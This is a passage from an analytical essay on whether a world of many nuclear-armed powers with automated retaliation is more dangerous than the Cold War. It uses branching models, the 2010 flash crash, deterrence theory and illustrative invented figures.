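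### When a chain dies out and when it spreads

A simple branching model, of the kind that epidemiologists use for infections, shows how far a cascade might spread. Let R be the average number of further firings that each firing triggers. The first firing triggers R others on average, those trigger R² more, and so on. If R is below one, the chain eventually dies out, and the expected total, including the first firing, is

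1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

If R is 0.5, the expected total is two firings. If R is 0.8, it is five, and if R is 0.95, it is 20, so small changes in R affect the total most when R is close to one. If R is above one, the sum has no limit, and the chain can spread until few systems are left to fire.

R is roughly the number of powers each firing hits, times the share of powers with automated retaliation, times the chance that a hit triggers an automatic system. The figures in the next two examples are invented.

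In the first example, each owner has one weapon and aims it at one enemy. A third of the owners have automated retaliation, and a hit triggers an automatic system 90 per cent of the time. R is then 1 × 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3, and the expected total is about 1.4 firings. Seven times out of ten, the first firing triggers no others.

The second example has 1,000 powers with larger arsenals, and half of the powers have automated retaliation. Each firing hits five other powers at random, and a hit triggers an automatic system 80 per cent of the time. R is 5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2, so on average the first firing triggers two others, those two trigger four, and those four trigger eight. The chain still has about an 11 per cent chance of dying out early by luck. If it doesn't, about 400 of the 500 automatic systems fire, and their weapons hit about 860 of the 1,000 powers.

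The table shows how changes to the second example would affect the result.

| Change | R | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | About 400 firings, unless the chain dies out early |
| Each firing hits two powers instead of five | 0.8 | About 5 firings on average |
| A fifth of powers have automated, instead of half | 0.8 | About 5 firings on average |
| A hit triggers a system 30 per cent of the time, instead of 80 | 0.75 | About 4 firings on average |

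Correct attribution could prevent even more firings. If every system in the second example fired only at the power that had hit it, the first firing would hit five powers, and on average two of them would fire back at the first power. Its system would already have fired, so the chain would end there, with an average of three firings instead of about 400. A long cascade therefore requires systems that misidentify the attacker or fire at bystanders as well.

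Most powers would aim at neighbours and rivals, whereas in the model they choose targets at random. A chain might therefore stay within one region, although a few powers with long target lists could spread it to others. R would also change over time. In a crisis, more owners might switch their systems on, and R could rise above one without anybody building a new weapon. Even if R were zero, a fault that many systems share could fire them all at once.

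### The flash crash of 2010

There is no record of automatic retaliation systems interacting, so writers often use a stock-market accident as evidence of what might happen. On 6 May 2010, after traders had spent years automating the market, the main American share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarises the official finding that one large sell order and subsequent selling by high-speed trading programs caused the fall.

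*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the military equivalent a "flash war", in which an error sets off attacks and counter-attacks too quickly for people to intervene. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same comparison with automated retaliation. The crash is good evidence that programs with different owners can make a disturbance much worse without any owner intending it, but it is not evidence of how large R would be for weapons.

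The analogy with a market crash makes a cascade of retaliation seem easier to stop than it would be. Falling prices help end a crash by attracting buyers, and an exchange can suspend trading. Nuclear explosions have no similar effect that would help end a war, and no authority could suspend everyone's retaliation.

In other ways the analogy makes a cascade look too likely. A trading program can keep selling, and every sale affects a price that all the other programs monitor. A retaliation system has a limited number of weapons, and if it fires only after explosions on its own territory, a war elsewhere won't trigger it.

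Missiles are also slower than trades. In the second example, a large cascade would take about ten rounds of firing, or about five hours if each round took half an hour. That might be long enough for some governments to switch their systems off. Systems that launched on warning would leave much less time, because each could fire before the incoming missiles landed.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a slower cascade, in which governments program fleets of border drones with fixed rules for responding to intrusions. Each response goes a little too far and crosses another country's limit, until the fighting becomes a world war. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows that a cascade could begin with weapons much smaller than nuclear ones.

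### Preventing a cascade

A hotline would let A's government tell B's that the launch was an accident. Connecting every pair of powers takes 36 hotlines for nine nuclear states, but would take 499,500 for 1,000 powers. A shared communications centre would need only one line to each power, but rivals would have to trust whoever ran it. A hotline also connects people, so it would help only if someone in B was alive and able to stop the automatic system.

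The recipient must also be sure that a message is genuine. Nazir and Imtiaz report in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that after India struck Pakistan on 10 May 2025, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated on social media. They consider the hotline between the two countries inadequate. In a cascade, someone might fake a confession to stop a country from retaliating, or fake a threat to make it retaliate.

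Launch notification, which means telling other countries about a rocket before it takes off, can prevent them from mistaking a test or a scientific launch for an attack. In 1995, according to Forrow and colleagues, Russian leaders took about eight minutes to conclude that a rocket from Norway was not part of an attack, which left less than four minutes before the deadline for ordering a nuclear response. But nobody can give advance notice of an accidental firing. The owner could only report it afterwards, ideally with the missiles' flight paths and targets.

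Ocean targeting means setting missiles to fall into the sea unless someone gives them other targets. American land-based missiles were set this way in 1998, but Russian missiles launched without specific instructions would have reverted to military targets already in their memory. Ocean targeting is useful if a fault launches a single missile, but it does little if an automatic retaliation system fires by mistake, because the system would supply the real targets with its launch order. Forrow and colleagues noted that the 1994 US-Russian agreement not to aim missiles at each other had not added even one second to the time needed to launch an attack.

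Delays are more promising. If B's system had to wait a day before retaliating, investigators might find out who fired and why. Nazir and Imtiaz favour a design called "default-to-delay", in which unusual readings slow a nuclear command system down. Forrow and colleagues wanted American missile submarines to need at least 24 hours to prepare a launch. According to IEET, a technology think tank, Barrett and his co-authors, who studied accidental war between the United States and Russia, considered moving submarines further from the other country's borders to give its leaders more time.

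A delay stops a cascade only if someone can use it to cancel the launch. If the accidental strike killed B's leaders, the system might wait a day and then fire. B could let surviving officers cancel the launch, but an enemy might then try to bribe or threaten them. Horowitz and colleagues think automation could make military communications harder to disrupt, which would help survivors reach both the system and the other government.

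For any of this to work, A must admit the accident in time and B must believe it. A's government may not know at first that its system has fired. It has to confirm what happened and contact B, possibly within the 7 to 13 minutes that a missile from a nearby submarine takes to arrive. Officials may also hesitate to admit that they have just killed thousands of people.

A country hit by an accidental launch has good reason to doubt the owner's explanation, because a deliberate attacker would also claim that the launch was an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine out of ten unexplained strikes are accidental and that the owner always says the strike was an accident, whether or not it was. The country then learns nothing from the claim, but should still think there is a 90 per cent chance that it is true. A single missile would make an accident easier to believe, since an attacker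 would probably fire more. But an automatic system that launched its whole arsenal would look exactly like a deliberate first strike.

A could make its claim more convincing by doing something an attacker would not do, such as disabling its remaining weapons while B's observers watched. But that would leave A defenceless against everyone else, and it might take days to arrange. B would also have to consider that if other powers saw a country destroy a city, call it an accident and avoid retaliation, one of them might do the same on purpose.

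## Comparing many powers with the two-power Cold War

The argument's conclusion is that a world of many nuclear-style powers is more dangerous than the Cold War was. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether war is more likely with two great powers or with several. Most of them were considering a handful of states, not thousands of actors, and they used "stable" in several different senses.

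### Three kinds of stability

A nuclear balance has first-strike stability, also called crisis stability, if no power could gain by attacking first, even in a crisis. It has arms-race stability if no power has a reason to build more weapons in response to a rival. A third kind of stability is a low risk of a launch by accident or mistake.

One change can improve stability in one sense and worsen it in another. The table shows the likely effects of five changes.

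| Change | Incentive to attack first | Arms race | Risk of an accidental or mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides build many more missiles and hide them | Falls | Speeds up | Rises, because there are more weapons |
| A state adopts launch on warning | Falls, because an attack might hit empty silos | Little effect | Rises |
| A state stores its warheads apart from its missiles | Rises, if an enemy can find the stores | Little effect | Falls |
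| A state automates retaliation and announces it | Falls, because killing its leaders no longer helps | Rivals may copy it | Rises, unless it stops leaders from launching in haste |
| A state builds defences against missiles | May rise, because it could block a weakened counterattack | Speeds up | Little effect |

Suppose two enemies each have ten missiles in known silos. Whoever fires first might destroy all ten of the other's. If each then builds 200 more and hides them in submarines, a surprise attack becomes pointless. But this buildup is an arms race, and it leaves the two sides with 21 times as many missiles that could be launched by mistake.

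The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito used a mathematical model to argue that some arms races lead to peace and some kinds of disarmament lead to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique of their work, objects that the model's results depend on questionable assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack and what a nuclear war would be like.

A conventional arms race can change the risk of accidental nuclear war. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models two effects of buying conventional forces. The purchases shift the balance of power, and they change how long a war lasts, which affects the chance that it escalates by accident into a nuclear exchange.

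The argument about automatic retaliation concerns the third kind of stability. Much of the debate comparing two powers with many is about the other two kinds, so showing that many powers deter one another well would not necessarily answer the argument.

### The case for two powers

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for a two-power world in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), using the Cold War as his example. Each superpower could retaliate after an attack, so neither dared to attack the other. Each was also strong enough to restrain its allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

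Two powers can also watch each other more easily. Waltz thought that states with many possible enemies would divide their attention and make more mistakes. Waltz (2000) later added that uncertainty about who is stronger grows with the number of states, partly because nobody can be sure how well a coalition will hold together.

Warnings are also simpler when there are only two powers. If one puts its bombers on alert, the other knows the message is meant for it, whereas in a world of nine powers, the other eight governments have to work out which of them it is threatening.

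The Cold War did not always fit this description. Cimbala (2017) points out in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that in 1973 Israel and Egypt drew the superpowers into a crisis with a credible threat of war. He also doubts Waltz's claim that each superpower had to oppose the other almost everywhere. For example, the United States refused to expand the ground war in Vietnam because it feared how the Soviet Union and China would react.

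### The case for many powers

In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued that wars should become less frequent and less intense as a world of two powers becomes a world of several. They called a system stable if it would probably keep its main features, with no state dominating, most states surviving and no large-scale war. This definition is broader than any of the three kinds of nuclear stability.

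One of their reasons was that lasting hatred is less likely with more powers, because an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next. In a world of two camps, every dispute sets the same enemies against each other.

Their other reason was limited attention. A government that must watch many others has less attention for each, and Deutsch and Singer thought that a state needs to focus on a rival to start an arms race or a war with it. Suppose a serious conflict takes at least 10 per cent of a government's foreign-policy attention (an invented figure). If governments divided their attention equally, no pair could reach that level with 12 or more powers, because each rival would get at most one eleventh.

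Real governments don't divide their attention equally. India and Pakistan would watch each other closely however many nuclear powers there were. Waltz drew the opposite conclusion from Deutsch and Singer about the effect of divided attention, but both may be right, because a distracted government may be less likely to start a war on purpose and more likely to enter one by accident.

Powers' limited attention to their rivals would give little protection against automatic retaliation, because a machine connected to a seismometer can fire at a rival its owner has ignored. If the owner is too busy to study the other 999 powers, the list of targets may also be out of date.

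Deutsch and Singer expected even systems with many powers to break down in the long run, but thought such a system might gain time if governments could slow or control the spread of nuclear weapons. In a note, they excluded from their argument the case in which weapons of mass destruction increase to "very high levels". Their article therefore supports having several great powers, but is little guide to a world with thousands of nuclear-style ones.

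### What past wars show

In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman tried to reconcile the two sides by separating two meanings of "bipolar". In the first, two hostile states are strong enough to defend themselves without allies. In the second, most states belong to one of two hostile camps. The world can be bipolar in one sense but not the other. During the Second World War there were two camps but more than two great powers. By the early 1970s two powers still dominated, but the camps had loosened.

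Wayman compared both measures with wars among the major powers between 1816 and 1965. In the twentieth century, wars were smaller when two states dominated, as Waltz's view would suggest, but there was more war when states had gathered into two camps, as Deutsch and Singer's view would suggest. The nineteenth-century data supported only the first finding.

He attributes the difference in size to how much the great powers need their allies. In 1914 Germany was outmatched and had only one ally in Europe, Austria-Hungary, so it backed Austria-Hungary unconditionally against Serbia, and a local dispute became a world war. A power that can defend itself alone can leave a reckless ally to face the consequences.

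If these findings carried over to a thousand nuclear-style powers, wars would tend to be larger because no two powers would dominate. How often wars broke out would depend on whether the powers formed two camps. But the data cover only a few major powers, mostly before nuclear weapons existed, and correlations cannot show what caused what. The data also concern deliberate war, so they don't measure the risk that a machine fires by mistake.

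### How the connections multiply

The number of pairs of powers grows much faster than the number of powers. N powers form N × (N − 1)/2 pairs, any of which could in principle go to war. A third power might also provoke a war between two others, which strategists call a catalytic war. The table shows the number of possible combinations of one provoker and two victims, and the share of attention each power could give to each of the others if it divided its attention equally.

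| Powers | Pairs | Attention for each other power | Ways for one power to set two others at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 3 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.5% | 252 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.1% | About 498.5 million |

Most of these pairs would never fight. A company in Brazil and a militia in Central Asia might have no quarrel and barely know of each other. If each of the 1,000 powers had three serious rivals, there would be 1,500 dangerous pairs, which is 0.3 per cent of the total. The number of dangerous pairs would then grow in proportion to the number of powers, not with its square. Even so, the average number of wars per year would match the Cold War's only if each of the 1,500 pairs were 1,500 times less likely to go to war than the United States and the Soviet Union were.

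The provoker need not be a nuclear power. Cimbala expects new technology to include cyberattacks that may be impossible to trace, which would make it easier to provoke a government or deceive an automatic system's sensors.

Extra powers could also make each machine less reliable. As an invented example, suppose every power tests one rocket a year, and every other power's system has a one in a billion chance of mistaking that rocket for an attack and firing. With two powers, there are two opportunities a year for such an error. With 1,000 powers there are 999,000, because each of the 1,000 systems can misread 999 foreign rockets. A 500-fold increase in systems therefore raises the average number of firings from this cause 499,500-fold.

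The fourth premise misses this effect because it adds up a fixed failure rate for each system. The effect would be much weaker if most systems could detect only rockets launched nearby, and it would not arise in systems that ignored rockets and waited for explosions.

### The American, Russian and Chinese triangle

A third major power is enough to complicate deterrence. Suppose three countries each want as many warheads as the other two combined. Each would need at least half of the three countries' total, so they cannot all succeed unless none of them has any warheads.

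A country may have a more modest goal, such as keeping enough warheads to retaliate after an attack, but that can be impossible too. Suppose, with invented figures, that each warhead fired at an enemy's missiles destroys half a warhead on average, and that a country feels safe only if 200 of its warheads would survive. Two countries with 400 warheads each would both feel safe, since an attacker firing all 400 would leave the other with 200.

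If three countries have 400 warheads each, two of them could attack the third with 800 and destroy all 400 of its warheads. Building more does not help if all three build equally, because any two of the forces together can still destroy the third.

The result changes if the weapons are harder to destroy. If it took ten warheads on average to destroy one, three countries would be safe with 250 warheads each. Nine would be safe with 1,000 each, even if eight of them attacked the ninth. Having more powers therefore threatens first-strike stability most when weapons are easy to find, and would matter little if every power had well-hidden submarines.

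For four decades, analysts of nuclear stability mostly considered Washington and Moscow. Nazir and Imtiaz cite a February 2025 warning by the Center for a New American Security that the two-power order was giving way to a more volatile three-power one because of China's nuclear buildup and the rapid development of military AI in all three countries. They write that China's growing arsenal will require the United States to plan for three-way deterrence for the first time.

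If the United States adds warheads to target new Chinese silos, Russia cannot tell whether they are meant for Russian silos instead. If Russia responds, China has more to worry about. American planners also have to guess whether Russia and China would fight together. Waltz thought such judgements about coalitions became harder with more powers.

New START limited only American and Russian strategic weapons, so it could not have solved the three-way problem. Its expiry still made the problem worse, because the two largest forces no longer have agreed limits. The three presidents who met in Shenzhen announced no talks on new limits.

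Nazir and Imtiaz also worry about speed. Russia has developed faster missiles and anti-satellite weapons, both of which leave less time to check a warning. All three countries are also adding AI to their nuclear systems. These are reasons to expect more danger, but they don't show how much. In some ways the triangle is still closer to the two-power Cold War than to a balance among three equals, because China's arsenal is far smaller than the other two and mostly not ready to fire.

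### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Waltz preferred a world with two great powers, yet he became the best-known defender of the slow spread of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf describes Waltz's 1981 paper, whose subtitle suggests that "more may be better", as the classic case for proliferation optimism. Optimists think the spread of nuclear weapons creates almost no risk that anyone will detonate one. Many also expect it to reduce conventional wars, and support giving the bomb to selected countries as long as it spreads gradually.

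The two positions fit together if nuclear weapons make strength easier to judge. Before 1945, a government had to guess whether it could win a war, and more powers made that guess harder. A nuclear state needs only to see that an enemy could destroy some of its cities. Waltz thought even a small chance of retaliation would deter an attack. In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (Waltz, 1990), he called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" that give their owners security at a reasonable cost. He also denied that a failure of deterrence would necessarily mean Armageddon.

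Scott Sagan, whose research found that complex organizations struggle to prevent accidents, disagreed with Waltz in a series of debates. Waltz reasoned about what a sensible state would do, while Sagan studied the armed forces that keep the weapons. They mainly disagreed about whether new nuclear states would meet three conditions.

When a state is building its first bombs, an enemy may be tempted to launch a preventive attack to destroy them before they are ready. According to Cimbala, Sagan thinks military organizations tend to favour striking first if they believe war is inevitable. Optimists reply that such strikes have been rare and did not lead to wider wars, but they made this argument before the attacks on Iran in 2026.

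Sagan doubts that every new nuclear state will protect its weapons well enough to retaliate. Waltz thinks a few hidden weapons are enough, because an attacker who knows of nine missiles, for example, can never be certain that there isn't a tenth.

Waltz expects any state to guard such dangerous weapons carefully against accidental or unauthorized use. Sagan thinks routines, secrecy and competing interests inside the armed forces can lead to such use even when leaders are careful.

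Automatic retaliation would change the balance between these positions by helping a weak state meet the second condition while making the third harder to meet. Waltz's case also relies on leaders who fear catastrophe, and their fear can prevent an automatic launch only if they have time to switch the system off.

Cimbala thinks theories that worked for two superpowers may not hold in a world of many nuclear states, particularly one that includes non-state actors. He expects the result to depend on whether power is evenly balanced and whether the new nuclear states are satisfied with what they have. He also doubts that leaders always act on the evidence. In 1914, weapons favoured the defender and a long, ruinous war was likely, which should have deterred everyone, but leaders persuaded themselves that quick mobilization and attack would bring a short war. Some also believed that mobilization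 could not be reversed once ordered.

### Why more deterrence may not mean fewer wars

The total risk of war could rise with the number of nuclear powers, even if Waltz is right that each extra power makes the others more cautious. As an invented example, if two powers each have a 0.5 per cent chance of deliberately starting a nuclear war in a given year, the average is 0.01 such wars per year. With nine powers, each might be more cautious because more enemies could retaliate.

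| Each power's yearly chance of starting a war | Average wars per year with nine powers | Compared with two powers |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 0.045 | 4.5 times as many |
| Falls to a third | 0.015 | 1.5 times as many |
| Falls to a ninth | 0.005 | Half as many |

Each power is more cautious in the last two rows, but the total risk of war falls only in the last. Because there are 4.5 times as many powers, each would have to be 4.5 times less likely to start a war than each of the original two just to keep the total risk the same. With 1,000 powers, each would have to be 500 times less likely.

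Brito and Intriligator (1996) argue in *Proliferation and the Probability of War* that to predict whether more nuclear powers would make deliberate war more or less likely, a model has to show how much each state's chance of war changes, as well as in which direction. They say most models in economics and political science cannot do this, and they advise caution about the whole formal debate. Their criticism applies equally to optimists and pessimists about proliferation.

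*Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (Intriligator and Brito, 1981) treated deliberate and accidental war separately, which matters because extra powers may affect the two differently. More powers might make each owner less likely to start a war on purpose, because the number of countries that might retaliate can frighten a leader who is considering an attack. There is no similar reason for more powers to make each owner's machines more reliable.

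By 1996, Brito and Intriligator thought accidents and other unintended behaviour were likely to be the main way the spread of nuclear weapons affects the chance of nuclear war. This is the strongest support for the five-premise argument in the formal literature, and it comes from economists who had argued that some arms races lead to peace. But it is a judgement about which kind of risk matters most and includes no accident rate, so it cannot show that the total would be higher than in the Cold War.

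The accident risk could also fall even as the number of powers rises. If new powers kept their weapons locked in storage, and the two largest felt safe enough to take theirs off alert, fewer weapons could be ready to launch.

### How new nuclear states have behaved

New nuclear states have some advantages in controlling their weapons. A government with 20 warheads has fewer crews, bases and communication links to supervise than one with 20,000. A new nuclear state may also not need to launch quickly if it can hide its weapons. China and Pakistan both built arsenals without keeping most of their weapons ready to fire.

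But small forces tend to become less safe in a crisis. Warheads in storage are useless in a sudden war, so a frightened government may move them, mount them on missiles and give officers more authority.

Nazir and Imtiaz count at least three nuclear crises between India and Pakistan, in 1999, 2019 and 2025. The first came only a year after Pakistan's first nuclear test. As Waltz would have predicted, none led to nuclear use, but nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting either.

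During the 2025 conflict, an Indian officer acknowledged using an AI targeting system and claimed it was 94 per cent accurate. Nazir and Imtiaz note that about one strike in 17 could therefore hit the wrong target. They worry that Pakistan might mistake an accidental hit on a missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead for the start of an attack on its nuclear force.

States may become more careful the longer they have nuclear weapons. Michael Horowitz's 2009 statistical study of military disputes supports the view that new nuclear states are more prone to conflict and become less so with experience.

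If so, the speed at which weapons spread matters as well as the final number of owners. Suppose the number of owners rises steadily from nine to 1,009 over 20 years, and each is inexperienced for its first ten. About half of all owners would still be inexperienced at the end. If the same growth took 100 years, only about a tenth would be. On these figures, Waltz's support for gradual spread makes more sense than his critics sometimes allow, but it would not help if AI suddenly made a weapon available to everyone.

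A 2016 reply to Sagan questions whether new nuclear states are accident-prone at all. Pessimists blame dangerous accidents on the habits of military organizations. According to the reply, they leave out another cause, which is that some leaders choose to challenge their neighbours soon after getting the bomb. Those challenges lead to crises, when an accident is much more likely to escalate than in peacetime. A comparison that leaves out the leaders' choices could therefore attribute danger the leaders created to bad organization.

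Suppose, with invented figures, that new and old nuclear states both have one serious accident every ten years, but new ones spend 20 per cent of their time in crises and old ones 2 per cent. New states would then have ten times as many accidents during crises, even though their organizations were equally reliable. Counting only those accidents would wrongly suggest that new states were worse at handling weapons.

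The reply changes the explanation for the danger more than the danger itself, at least for automatic retaliation. If new owners provoke more crises, they will switch on their automatic systems more often, and the danger to a target city is much the same whether the cause is a careless army or an ambitious president. The cause does matter for prevention, because better locks would not stop leaders from provoking crises.

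### How safe was the Cold War?

For 42 years, from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, neither superpower fired a nuclear weapon at the other. This does not show that the two-power balance was safe. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent per year, the chance of avoiding one throughout that period would have been 66 per cent. At 5 per cent per year, it would still have been 12 per cent.

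Even if the Cold War peace was not luck, the number of powers may not have caused it. Cimbala says there were more than enough reasons for it, including memories of the Second World War and both superpowers' ability to get most of what they wanted without fighting. The world might have been much less peaceful with two other superpowers, or just as safe with many cautious powers.

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it, so anyone who looks back on the Cold War is bound to find that humanity survived. Some philosophers think this makes our survival worthless as evidence of how safe we were.

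Others think our survival is evidence that the yearly risk was low. Suppose 100 histories had a yearly risk of war of 1 per cent, another 100 had a risk of 5 per cent, and any war killed everyone. After 42 years, about 66 of the safer histories and 12 of the more dangerous ones would still have people in them. Someone who knew only that he was in one of these 78 histories should think there is an 85 per cent chance that it is one of the safer ones. The objection is that nobody would be alive to observe the other 122, so it may be a mistake to reason as though we had been drawn at random from all 200.

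The dispute matters less for wars that leave survivors, as most nuclear wars probably would. Billions of people would have remembered a nuclear war in 1983 that killed 200 million, so the fact that none happened is evidence that such wars were not very frequent. False alarms are better evidence, because people usually survive them whether the world is safe or dangerous, and there were enough of them to count.

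Hellman says it is hard to estimate a yearly risk from such incidents. Engineers can usually classify a cooling pump as working or broken, but crises vary in severity, and it is often difficult to tell which of two was more dangerous. Human decisions add further uncertainty. He still thinks an estimate can be useful even if it could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100.

An error of that size could change which world appears more dangerous. Suppose the Cold War risk was about 1 per cent per year, but could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. A world with a 3 per cent yearly risk would be 30 times as dangerous as the Cold War at the low end of that range, but less than a third as dangerous at the high end. A world with a 50 per cent yearly risk would be more dangerous than the Cold War anywhere in the range. A rough estimate can therefore settle the comparison only if the risks are very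 far apart.

### Two large arsenals and many small ones

A world of many powers would differ from the Cold War in more than the number of owners. During the Cold War, two governments owned tens of thousands of weapons and kept many on high alert. A thousand owners with ten weapons each would have 10,000, fewer than the nine nuclear states have today. The table compares two hypothetical worlds that differ in this way.

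| | Two-power world | Many-power world | Many-power world relative to two-power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 2 | 1,000 | 500 times as many |
| Weapons | 60,000 | 10,000 | One sixth |
| Weapons on high alert | 10,000 | 500 | One twentieth |
| Automatic retaliation systems | 1 | 100 | 100 times as many |

Which world looks more dangerous depends on the type of accident. For a bomb falling from an aircraft or a missile catching fire, the number of weapons is the best guide, and the two-power world is worse. For a hasty launch caused by a false warning, the number of warning systems and weapons on alert matters more. For accidental firing by an automatic system, the number of such systems is the natural starting point, and by that measure the many-power world is 100 times worse if the systems are equally reliable.

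Cold War critics attributed much of the danger to keeping weapons ready to fire. In their 1962 New Left Review essay *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller observed that each side had scattered its weapons and kept them aimed at the enemy around the clock. They thought it impossible to fit every weapon with a safety lock that would hold it until it was needed. Their objection would apply less to 1,000 owners who kept their weapons in storage, but it would apply fully to an automatic system, which must be able to release its weapons at any moment while it is switched on.

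The harm from each failure also differs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two-power world has a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that kills 300 million people. That is an average of 3 million deaths per year. Suppose also that the many-power world has an accidental firing every ten years on average, and that each kills one million people, for an average of 100,000 deaths per year. Accidental firings would then be ten times as frequent as the superpower war but cause a thirtieth of the deaths.

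If one accidental firing in 50 starts a cascade that kills 1.5 billion people, a cascade would happen once in 500 years on average and add 3 million deaths per year. That would make the two worlds almost equally deadly. If one firing in ten started a cascade, the many-power world would be about five times as deadly. The comparison therefore depends far more on the small chance of a cascade than on the much larger chance of a single firing.

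Those totals leave out deliberate war among the 1,000 powers. If each power had a one in 100,000 chance per year of starting a war that killed 10 million people, that would add 100,000 deaths per year on average. If the chance were one in 1,000, deliberate war alone would kill an average of 10 million people per year, more than three times the toll in the two-power world.
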